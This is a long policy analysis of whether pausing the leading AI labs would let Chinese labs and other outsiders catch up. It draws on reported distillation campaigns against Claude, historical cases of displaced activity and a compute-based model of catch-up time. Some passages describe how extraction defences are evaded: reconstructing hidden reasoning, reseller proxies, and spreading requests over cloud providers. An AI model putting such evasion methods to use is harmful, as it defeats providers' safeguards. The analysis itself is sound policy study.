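Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that all three American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service.

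The reported numbers have grown since February. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million conversations with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September, it said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of these, and its campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks, the skills most useful for automating AI research. Some of the growth may reflect better detection.

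These accusations come from companies that compete with the accused. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But some evidence comes from China. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how distillation is done, including unauthorised distillation.

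How much a developer gains from another model's answers is much less certain than how many it collects. In the clearest experiment, DeepSeek used answers from its large R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. After this distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI calculates that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on one science test and hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test. This large difference suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much a developer gains.

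Epoch AI therefore looked for cases that covered a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, and perform only somewhat worse on many tasks. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

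Nobody outside the Chinese labs can directly measure the effect of distillation. Outside researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and CNAS points out that they have neither the model nor the data. Each run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Copied methods, second-hand data, staff and theft

Trailing developers also learn which methods work. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small university team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Knowing that something is possible saves a great deal of searching. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a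 source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

In a pause, trailing developers would lose the leaders' new methods, even if those methods would have helped the leaders just as much. Epoch AI doubts that copying does much to close the gap, because leaders copy too. American labs can read about DeepSeek's inventions, and a method that helps both sides equally doesn't change the gap. This is a good reason to expect followers to stay behind in normal times, but it doesn't rule out that losing the leaders' methods would slow them considerably in a pause.

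Training material also gets cheaper with age. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result. ChinaTalk says the leading labs pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, which are often sold more widely, and for far less, months later. A lab willing to wait can spend the savings on chips. CNAS says China's own industry for such material is relatively undeveloped, and suspects that this makes Chinese labs more dependent on distillation.

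If the leading labs paused, companies that make environments would lose their best customers and have less reason to develop expensive new environments. They might also sell their existing stock cheaply to anyone still training models. Developers outside those labs would then gain at first and lose later, unless they could pay for new environments themselves. China has plenty of experts who could write the tasks, but organising them would take time and money.

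During a pause, staff at the leading labs would have more reason to leave and could move to trailing developers. At present the leading labs attract more talent than they lose. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times, so some would probably consider going to China if their lab stopped, though joining a nearby start-up would be easier.

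Theft is the hardest route to assess, since the victims may not know about it. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. A thief who copied a model's weights would match the leader at once, without any training. If the American labs keep racing, China might obtain each new model soon after they build it. A pause that gave the labs time to improve their security could leave them with a larger usable lead, even if their measured lead shrank.

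### How long it takes to catch a leader that has stopped

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. This is a lag, so it says how long ago the leaders had the abilities that the followers have now. The time China needs to reach today's American level is a forecast, and may be quite different:

catch-up time = lag × leader's former pace ÷ follower's pace after the leader stops

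A follower seven months behind a paused leader would catch up in seven months if it could match the leader's former pace, or in 14 months at half that pace.

The two measures also diverge when the leader makes a sudden jump, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) showed with Kimi K3 in July. By Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was about as good as American models released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Anthropic had released the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in April, but that release did not affect the measured lag because Kimi K3 was far below Mythos Preview's level. Extending the Chinese trends forward, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach that level 8.6 to 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, depending on whether the trend was for the fastest individual labs or all of China. The think tank IAPS expects such a model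 in February 2027, ten months after the release. Those dates come from trends in which Chinese labs always had newer American models to learn from, so a pause would probably have made the wait longer.

ChinaTalk has the most detailed estimate of China's dependence. It starts from the 13-month lead that IFP expects American labs to have because of their advantage in chips. IFP estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk thinks other forms of fast-following also help a little, and concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without any fast-following. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

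These numbers fit Epoch AI's judgement about compute. At IFP's rate, a recovery of 6.5 months equals two doublings, or four times as many chips. A tenfold saving would be worth nearly 11 months, leaving China only about two months behind. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because IFP and Epoch AI both rely on DeepSeek's experiments. The result is also very sensitive to the ratio. If the true American advantage were five to one, compute alone would account for the whole lag, with none left to attribute to distillation.

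ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months describes a China that had never been able to follow anyone. In a pause, Chinese labs would keep everything they had already learned, so the estimate suggests an upper limit on how long they would take to catch up, not a forecast. If its assumptions hold and China's compute keeps growing as before, Chinese labs working entirely alone would reach today's American level in 13 to 14 months. They would need only six or seven months if today's American models went on helping them as much as new ones do.

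The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It does not show a calculation, but it puts the present lead at four to eight months, which implies that Chinese labs would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the leaders' former pace. That is plausible. Chinese labs would not slow down immediately, because most of the proposed pauses let the leading labs go on selling models that are better than anything in China. If Chinese labs kept up the old pace for four months, then covered the last three months of a seven-month lead at half speed, they would need ten months to catch up.

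ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for models that the labs have not yet released. New limits on renting chips abroad may make China take even longer to catch up. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by VOA.

Bessent's objection is therefore weak against a full stop of six months, because China probably would not overtake the United States in that time. It is strong against a two-year stop, during which China probably would overtake unless it slowed down too or chip shortages held it back. For a stop of about a year, the estimates are too uncertain to tell. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could resume if China came close, but this is true only if the labs had kept their staff, chips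 and training data ready. The reply also supports part of the objection, because it means Chinese progress would limit how long a pause on American labs alone could last.

A slowdown would shrink the lead more gradually than a pause. Each further step in ability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took, so labs that give up a share of their compute lose less ground than that share suggests. At IFP's rate, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to shrink the lead noticeably but not eliminate it.

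### Doubts about distillation

Several people who train models think the importance of distillation is exaggerated, including Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3. After Anthropic's February disclosure, he went through the campaigns lab by lab in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. MiniMax and Moonshot together might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but Lambert still doesn't think distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities. Answers from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

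His main technical point is that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. Distilled examples mainly help the model solve some of the tasks at the start, so that it has successes to learn from. DeepSeek showed that these examples are optional when an early version of R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, although less efficiently and with some odd habits. If American models disappeared, Chinese labs could use reinforcement learning alone, pay human experts for examples or distil from one another.

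CNAS replies that well-run firms in a very competitive market would hardly go to such trouble for nothing. This is fair, but their behaviour shows only that distillation is cheaper than the alternatives, and a lab might manage without it by spending more. Lambert also wrote before the much larger campaigns of the spring and summer, and his argument about reinforcement learning doesn't cover the use of American models as graders, which may become more important as tasks get harder to check.

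DeepSeek's V4 Pro offers some support for Lambert. It lagged by about eight months in the American government's tests, roughly the Chinese average, although Anthropic had caught DeepSeek distilling very little from its models. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies, or without being caught. ByteDance's experience points the other way. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result, though he did not say by how much.

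Zhang's reason was that distillation could help ByteDance close the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leaders. Distilled models do sometimes surpass the models they learn from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus model, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 are another example. Hindustan Times therefore goes too far when it compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. A skilled follower can combine what it copies with its own work, so the end of distillation would slow Chinese labs but not stop them.

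The evidence makes a large slowdown likely, but its size is very uncertain. Most of the evidence is consistent with the Chinese labs' pace falling by a quarter to a half, starting some months into a pause.

### Pausing research or delaying releases

Governments could instead make labs hold new models back for safety tests while research continues. ChinaTalk gives an example in which learning from released American models moves Chinese labs six months ahead, and American labs hold each model for an extra six months. Chinese labs would then get new models to learn from about six months later, so the true gap between American and Chinese labs would stay much the same and might widen. The gap would look smaller to the public because the best American models would be unreleased.

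A pause on research and a delay in release cut off different things:

| What followers gain from | Research pause, with old models still on sale | Delay in release, with research continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Continues from old models, but no better ones appear | Better models appear, but later |
| Copied methods | Few new methods to copy | New methods leak through staff and become public later |
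| Data and environments | Old stock gets cheaper, fewer new products | Labs keep buying, and resale continues |
| Hired staff | More people have reason to leave | Little change |
| Theft | Nothing newer to steal | Unreleased models to steal |

Delaying releases would protect the American lead better than limiting research, but the acceleration loop would continue on unreleased models, with even less outside scrutiny than now. Outside research would fall while research at the covered labs would not, so the leakage rate would not apply, because there would be no lost research for outsiders to offset. A government that fears China most will prefer a delay, but it will need limits on research if its main fear is the loop itself.

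Under Amodei's waiting period, labs could not use a new model for AI research for 60 to 90 days, but they could still sell it. Customers could then do AI research with the model before its own developer could, and distillers could start copying it. The AI Futures Project, which suggests a limit of about nine months, welcomes models reaching the public before they speed up research inside the lab, because society gets time to respond. But a longer limit would also give outsiders a longer head start. Delaying release by the same period would remove that head start, though it would also keep the public uninformed for longer.

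### Start-ups and universities in the same position

Much of this also applies to American outsiders. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for anyone, because a small group can pay for a model's answers as it goes instead of committing to a cluster. His own team used millions of GPU hours, partly on a government supercomputer, to generate training data for Olmo 3. Academics used to worry about the labs' ban on training competing models, but Lambert knows of no action against the smaller developers.

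American start-ups also build on the leaders' work indirectly. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies, describes a chain in which Chinese labs allegedly extract abilities from Western models and publish open weights, which Western companies then lawfully train further. A pause would eventually slow everyone in this chain, but the start-ups at the end would notice last because they would first receive the Chinese models already in preparation.

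Domestic outsiders would probably lose less than Chinese ones from a pause, at least at first. They can hire people from the paused labs without asking anyone to emigrate, and they can rent the labs' models openly. A small group can also get far with good public information, as the university team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 showed. But IFP's estimates in months don't apply to domestic outsiders, because they are based on the computing power of Chinese labs. A university department has far less computing power than Moonshot, so it depends more on other people's models and would struggle to train a successor once those stopped improving.

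### Defences and their reported effect

The leading labs have made distillation harder in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to spot extraction attempts. They have moved to close a loophole, discovered in August, that exposed the reasoning. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

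Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. The amount of data that still gets out could also be considerable. If each of the 180 million messages contained 10,000 tokens, the low end of the range Lambert uses, the total would be 1.8 trillion tokens. Cutting that by 99% would leave 18 billion, more than four times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into its small models, and cutting it by 90% would leave 180 billion. However, matching a leading model takes far more data than DeepSeek's experiment did, and answers without the reasoning are usually less useful.

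Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A customer who uses Claude to write software has to see the files it edits and the tests it runs, so its sequence of actions is visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can train on those actions, check the code by running it and continue with its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk reports that researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Resellers known in China as transfer stations offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

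Distillation is also harder to detect when it goes through cloud companies. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the model's developer. CNAS notes that a distiller can spread its requests over several such services, so that no company sees the whole campaign. Sharing records would help expose the campaign but would weaken the privacy promise that hospitals and banks pay for.

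Chinese labs seem to be slowing, but it is hard to say why, because new limits on overseas chip rental took effect at nearly the same time as the defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the labs' lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six, if those defences hold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two measures affect different stages of development. Losing distillation should show up sooner, in the smaller updates that labs make by post-training, while a shortage of rented chips does more harm to the large training runs behind flagship models.

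Anthropic might give up 5 to 7% of its revenue because of its defences. In a full stop, such defences would conflict with the requirement to use all computing power for outside customers, because labs would be under pressure to find buyers and have less reason to turn away suspicious ones. A government that ordered a stop would therefore have to let labs leave some chips idle or pay them for the business they refused.

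If good defences against distillation had already cut Chinese labs off from American models, those labs would start a pause further behind but lose less when the American labs stopped. They would also have had to build their own environments, data and training systems. Some Chinese researchers told Hindustan Times that AI systems that build their own successors may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have. ByteDance, which has other income, is already accepting weaker models while it becomes more self-sufficient.

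## What earlier bans and pauses displaced

During a pause, outsiders might not do all the AI research their models and chips would allow. No government has tried pausing only the leading AI labs. But governments have often restricted an activity in one place or for one group while leaving others free to continue it, and researchers have tracked what moved. The best-documented cases are carbon pricing, China's ban on bitcoin mining and US limits on funding stem-cell research. Each only partly resembles AI research, so the figures from these cases are not forecasts of what a pause would displace.

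### Carbon prices and heavy industry

Since 2005, the EU's Emissions Trading System has required power stations and factories to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Critics warned that industry would move to countries without a carbon price. Economists have tested this by simulating economies with and without a carbon price and by studying what happened after governments introduced one.

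*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) compares evidence from simulations, including leakage rates from 25 studies, with evidence from actual trade and emissions. Two other papers also use actual trade and emissions. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* (Teusch, D’Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) studies heavy industry, including cement and steel plants. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu) covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020.

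Companies with sites in several countries should find it easiest to shift production. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) therefore tracked Europe's share of each company's emissions for 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014. The European scheme regulated 261 of them. If the regulated companies were moving production out of Europe, that share should have fallen faster for them than for the others.

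| Study | Evidence | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 simulation studies | 27% on average, ranging from −8% to 90% |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues | Trade in manufactured goods | 3% at the median, 14% on average |
| Teusch and colleagues | Trade in heavy industry | About 13%, by a rough calculation |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Shifts inside multinationals | None found, and rates above 14% ruled out |

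The observed rates are mostly lower than the simulated ones, partly because studies of trade or of individual companies miss the effect of world fuel prices, which simulations can include. When Europe burns less fuel, those prices fall and other countries burn more. Carbon prices were also low for much of the period, and Europe gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, thinks low prices and protective measures can explain why researchers have found so little leakage. It adds that companies can't easily move factories and that many other factors influence where they produce.

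A carbon price also lets a factory keep running if its owner pays. Under a full stop on AI research, the covered labs couldn't pay to continue, so the low rates in the table are weak evidence of how people would respond to it. They are more relevant to a mild rule, such as Amodei's waiting period, which a lab could follow without much difficulty.

New investment seems to move more readily than existing production. When Chen and colleagues pooled the observational studies, they found a statistically significant effect on investment but not on trade in goods or on transfers within firms. The effect on investment was stronger in industries with less money tied up in plant. A study of German companies, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite, likewise found that the extra foreign investment came from a small group of less capital-intensive firms.

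Some of the assets used in AI research are hard to move and others are easy to move. A lab's existing data centre is about as hard to move as a steelworks. Its next data centre could be built elsewhere, and an investor who has not yet committed money can very easily choose a different company. Studies that looked only at existing sites during the first year of a pause would probably miss much of this shift in new construction and investment.

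China's regional trial schemes suggest that even a mild rule can have substantial effects. The average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne, and the studies covered about four years. Even so, according to Chen and colleagues, companies directed investment to places outside the schemes, and regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms. This may be because moving between Chinese provinces is easier than moving abroad. Under a pause on a few named labs, work could move even more easily, from one company to another in the same city. Some of the simulations suggest that size thresholds also push resources towards the smaller firms that a scheme exempts.

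In the simulations, the leakage rate falls by nearly five points for every additional ten percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covers. In one simulation, the leakage caused by lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined Europe's effort. The drop was so large because China has a large market and energy-intensive industry. If AI research works in a similar way, bringing in one large outsider would reduce leakage more than bringing in many small ones.

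Some leakage rates are negative. The regulated multinationals reduced their emissions outside Europe as well as inside it, perhaps because they used the same cleaner technology everywhere. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also describe how higher costs can reduce foreign emissions. When producing in Europe becomes more expensive, a company moves some production abroad, but its average costs rise and it sells less in total. Its foreign emissions increase only if the shift abroad outweighs the drop in sales.

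Outside AI research could shrink in a pause too, though because trailing developers would have less new technology to adopt.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses, and a correct guess earns new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses the whole network makes per second. China had long been the largest centre of mining when its government banned it in June 2021, but its share of the hashrate was already falling sharply, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

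Bitcoin's hashrate fell to a low of 57 exahashes (57 × 10^18 guesses) per second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had risen to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248. These figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Daily readings are noisy because analysts infer them from how often miners succeed, but the network clearly recovered within about six months.

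The United States gained the most. In autumn 2021, Rauchs reported that its share of the hashrate had risen from 16.8% at the end of April to 35.4% at the end of August, while Kazakhstan's had risen from 8.2% to 18.1%. By January 2022 the American share was 37.8%. The main US mining states offered fairly cheap electricity, space to install machines and, in some cases, favourable laws.

Kazakhstan's gain didn't last. Its share fell to 13.2% by January, after power cuts, a week without internet and a government crackdown on unregistered miners. Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, but its share fell below 5%, perhaps because its central bank wanted to outlaw mining. Like mining, large AI data centres need a host country with reliable power and a government that wants the industry.

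Many Chinese miners seem never to have stopped. The hashrate that miners reported from China fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many miners had kept mining in secret, making their machines appear to be in other countries, and then grew confident enough to use local connections again. In January 2022 China still had 21% of the world's hashrate, the second-largest share.

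This makes it less clear that mining recovered quickly abroad. The shares and totals imply that global hashrate grew by about 67 exahashes per second between August and January. China's reported return accounts for about 40 of these and American growth for 28, while the rest of the world changed little overall. Some of the Chinese machines were probably already running in August under foreign addresses, so the August figures overstate how much mining had left China.

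A full calculation of the leakage rate would also need to separate hidden mining in China from leakage, which is increased mining elsewhere. Hidden mining means that the ban reduced mining less than it appeared to.

Bitcoin's design helps displaced mining recover because the software releases new coins at a nearly constant rate, however many machines compete for them. If half the machines switch off, the others soon earn about twice as many coins each, which gives their owners a strong reason to buy more. AI research has no such automatic reward. Investors might put more money into unpaused start-ups, but only if they believed those companies could succeed.

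The mining machines were easy to move because each works on its own and needs little more than electricity, cooling and a modest internet connection. AI chips are portable too, but large training runs need them close together. Small experiments and reinforcement learning have less need for this. An AI developer can also rent chips in another country, which is faster than shipping them.

Mining also needs no research team. A machine makes the same guesses in Texas as it did in Sichuan, so counting guesses fairly measures what moved. If a thousand chips moved from a paused lab to a start-up, the start-up would still need people who knew which experiments to run. The rapid recovery of mining is therefore better evidence of how fast computing power can move than of how fast research can.

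Legal risk affected miners unequally, because small operators could use electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many sites. A covered lab would have trouble hiding more than small projects, since it has well-known offices, large data centres and thousands of employees, any of whom might report it. If a wider ban also covered individuals and small firms, they might hide quite well.

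### Limits on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only with cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells) that already existed. American scientists could still study new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

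In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also had its breakthrough in 1998. The policy did not affect that field, so it gives an idea of how the American position in stem-cell research would otherwise have developed.

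In 2001, American output relative to foreign output was about 51% lower than this comparison predicted. The shortfall was nearly 59% in 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the early loss may have come from uncertainty about what Bush would decide, because he had put new grants on hold before announcing the policy.

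The best-known universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors for it by 2006. Most state funding arrived too late to start the recovery. Working with foreign researchers also helped. Papers by joint American and foreign teams declined in 2001 but not afterwards.

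The 59% shortfall does not determine the leakage rate, because Furman and colleagues measured American research relative to foreign research. Suppose each side would have produced 100 papers. That shortfall could mean that American output fell to 41 and foreign output stayed at 100, with no research moving abroad. It could also mean that American output fell to 60 and foreign output rose to 146. If the policy caused that whole rise, the leakage rate would be 46 ÷ 40, or 115%.

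Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) were more optimistic in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. Using 1,847 papers, they found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Between 1999 and 2010, American scientists were involved in 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as for RNA interference.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since both found an early setback and a later recovery. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so the setback barely affects a total that runs to 2010. Furman and colleagues' year-by-year results are more useful for judging a temporary pause, since a pause might end before outsiders had recovered anything.

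Research also moved within the United States. Several states started funding programmes, and after 2007 their publications rose well above those of states without them. California accounted for 30% of American papers. Vakili and colleagues attribute part of this to state funding, although some of these states already had strong research. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given their countries an opening in regenerative medicine.

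Countries with stricter rules did worse. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, that restricted research on human embryonic stem cells, typically by making it illegal. These countries contributed to 25% of the world's papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Public attitudes may explain part of this gap. Even so, scientists seem to find it much easier to replace lost government money than to get around a ban.

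For the leading AI labs, a pause would be closer to a ban, because they already use private money and raising more would not give them permission to continue. Unpaused developers would have the freedom that Harvard had, and those with rich backers would be best placed to use it. A typical university department would probably gain much less.

A shortage of skills slowed the movement of stem-cell research. In 2001, only a handful of laboratories in the world could isolate the cells and keep them alive, so Americans had few foreign partners to choose from. The know-how behind AI research is spread across more companies, so a start-up that hired experienced staff and rented chips might get going faster than Harvard did, though it would still need time to build its data and software.

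### The pause on gain-of-function research

From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. These were experiments that might make the viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals. The pause initially stopped about 20 projects, but officials later let roughly half of them continue.

It is unclear how much of the remaining work moved to other countries or other funders. Some people cite the American grant that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan during those years, but it began before the pause, so it is not evidence of displacement, whether or not the work counted as gain-of-function research. A study could provide stronger evidence by following the scientists whose projects stopped, checking whether foreign laboratories took up the same experiments, and comparing those scientists with virologists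 whom the pause did not affect. With so few projects, even a careful study might miss a real effect.

This research is difficult to move because it needs secure laboratories, which are expensive to build and require official approval. AI research is also expensive at large scale, but it does not require approval, and a researcher can test a new training method on a few rented chips.

### Interruptions at single AI labs in 2026

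The closest tests of a pause in AI itself have been short interruptions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. There is no established estimate of how much research or business any of these interruptions moved to rivals.

New models from rivals are poor evidence of displacement. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, but developers plan large training runs months ahead, so both companies must have begun the work well before Fable 5 went offline. If an interruption of a few weeks led a rival to start a new project, the resulting model would appear much later, when many other things had also changed.

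Customers can respond faster, because a software company that rents a model can often switch to another supplier within a day if its own software works with both. Some Fable 5 customers presumably switched, while others could have used an older Claude model or waited. A researcher could estimate how much use moved to rivals by comparing businesses that depended on Fable 5 with similar businesses that used other models. If the first group's use of Claude fell by 100 units, and its use of rivals' models rose by 60 units more than the second group's did, rivals would have taken up 60% of the lost use.

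That percentage would describe customers, most of whom do no AI research. To study the acceleration loop, the researcher would need to look only at customers who build AI and find out whether their research continued at the same pace with the substitute. Rival labs have much of this information and little reason to share it.

OpenAI's pauses concern research more directly, but they were short and covered only part of the company's work. Its researchers still had their jobs and could expect the training to resume, so they had little reason to leave, and investors had little reason to move their money. Even if no research moved, that would not show what would happen in a year-long compulsory pause.

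Anthropic's delay of its next main training run may be easier to study because the company gave a minimum length when it announced the delay. Researchers could compare departures before and after the announcement at Anthropic and at a lab that didn't delay, and see whether the people who left joined unpaused developers. They could also check whether Anthropic gave up any rented chips and who took them. If it kept its staff and chips, any leakage would have to come from outsiders who expanded on their own.

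## How much of the acceleration loop the leak could sustain

If only the leading labs were paused, outsiders would have models several months behind the best, perhaps a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power, and fewer new methods to copy. Their speed would depend on how much research speeds up with more computing power and with better models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines both effects in one equation to study competition between leading labs. He doesn't consider outsiders during a pause, so estimating their speed means putting other numbers into his equation.

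### From compute to speed

The equation is

speed of progress = φ × (x × K)^ε

K is a lab's total computing power and x is the share it spends on making models more capable, so x × K is its research compute. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage by which research speed rises when research compute rises by 1%. The factor φ is the productivity of the lab's current models, or how much progress a given research effort yields with their help. In the acceleration loop, better models raise φ, which brings still better models sooner.

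Gan assumes an ε of 0.5 rather than measuring it. At that value, speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so a lab with four times the compute works only twice as fast. Some diminishing returns are plausible, because a lab with few chips tests its most promising ideas, and a lab with more chips also tests weaker ones.

His scenario begins when AI can do all the coding that AI research requires, and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts in every scientific field. Over this period φ rises tenfold. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. Labs that spend half their compute on research get through the whole period in 18 months, taking about 15 months for the first half of the distance and three for the second.

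The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". In the project's published forecasts, according to Gan, the median length of this period is between 9 and 18 months, depending on the forecaster, and the 90th percentile is between 3.6 and 15.5 years. The results for outsiders are therefore illustrations, most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

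### A sixteenth of the compute

Suppose the leading labs stop just as AI takes over the coding, and the outsiders have equally good models but one-sixteenth of the research compute. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, the outsiders start at a quarter of the leaders' speed.

Because φ depends only on how good the models are, leaders and outsiders need the same total amount of research to reach the end. A convenient unit is what the leaders could do in one month at their starting capacity. Their capacity doubles each year, so in 18 months they do

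(2^1.5 − 1) × 12 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 31.7 units.

Outsiders whose compute never grew would do a quarter of a unit each month and would need 4 × 31.7 ≈ 127 months, more than ten years. If their compute doubles every six months, like the leaders', the time T in months has to satisfy

¼ × (2^(T/12) − 1) × 12 ÷ ln 2 = 31.7

and T is about 37. If their compute doubles only once a year, their research capacity takes two years to double and T is about 53.

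| Who does the research | Research compute at the start (leaders = 1) | Compute doubles every | Months to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs without a pause | 1 | 6 months | 18 |
| Outsiders, pooled | 1/16 | 6 months | 37 |
| Outsiders, pooled | 1/16 | 12 months | 53 |
| Outsiders, pooled | 1/16 | Never | 127 |
| Outsiders with a tenth of the paused research compute added | 1/16 + 1/10 | 6 months | 30 |
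| Ten outside groups that share nothing | 1/160 each | 6 months | 55 |

The 37-month figure is easy to check. With a sixteenth of the leaders' compute, the outsiders start four doublings behind, so after 24 months they would have as much as the leaders started with. From there they would need at most another 18 months, for a total of at most 42. The research they did in the first 24 months saves them about five months, which brings the total down to 37.

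For the same reason, the elasticity matters little while compute keeps growing. If the leaders' 18 months stay fixed, the outsiders would need 30 months at an elasticity of 0.25 and 41 months at an elasticity of 1. If compute never grew, they would need 47 months and 81 years, respectively. The compute ratio is uncertain and has a moderate effect. Outsiders with an eighth of the leaders' compute would need 32 months, and those with a thirty-second would need 42. If the leaders' period lasted nine months instead of 18, outsiders with a sixteenth of their compute would need 23 months, and if it lasted 36, they would need 58.

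So the main concern is the assumption about how fast the outsiders' compute grows. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, but Chinese labs have been losing access to rented chips abroad, and a university's cluster may not grow for years. The 37-month figure is probably too low for most outsiders. It best fits a well-funded company that can buy chips as freely as the leaders do now.

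### Why leaked compute counts for more than its share

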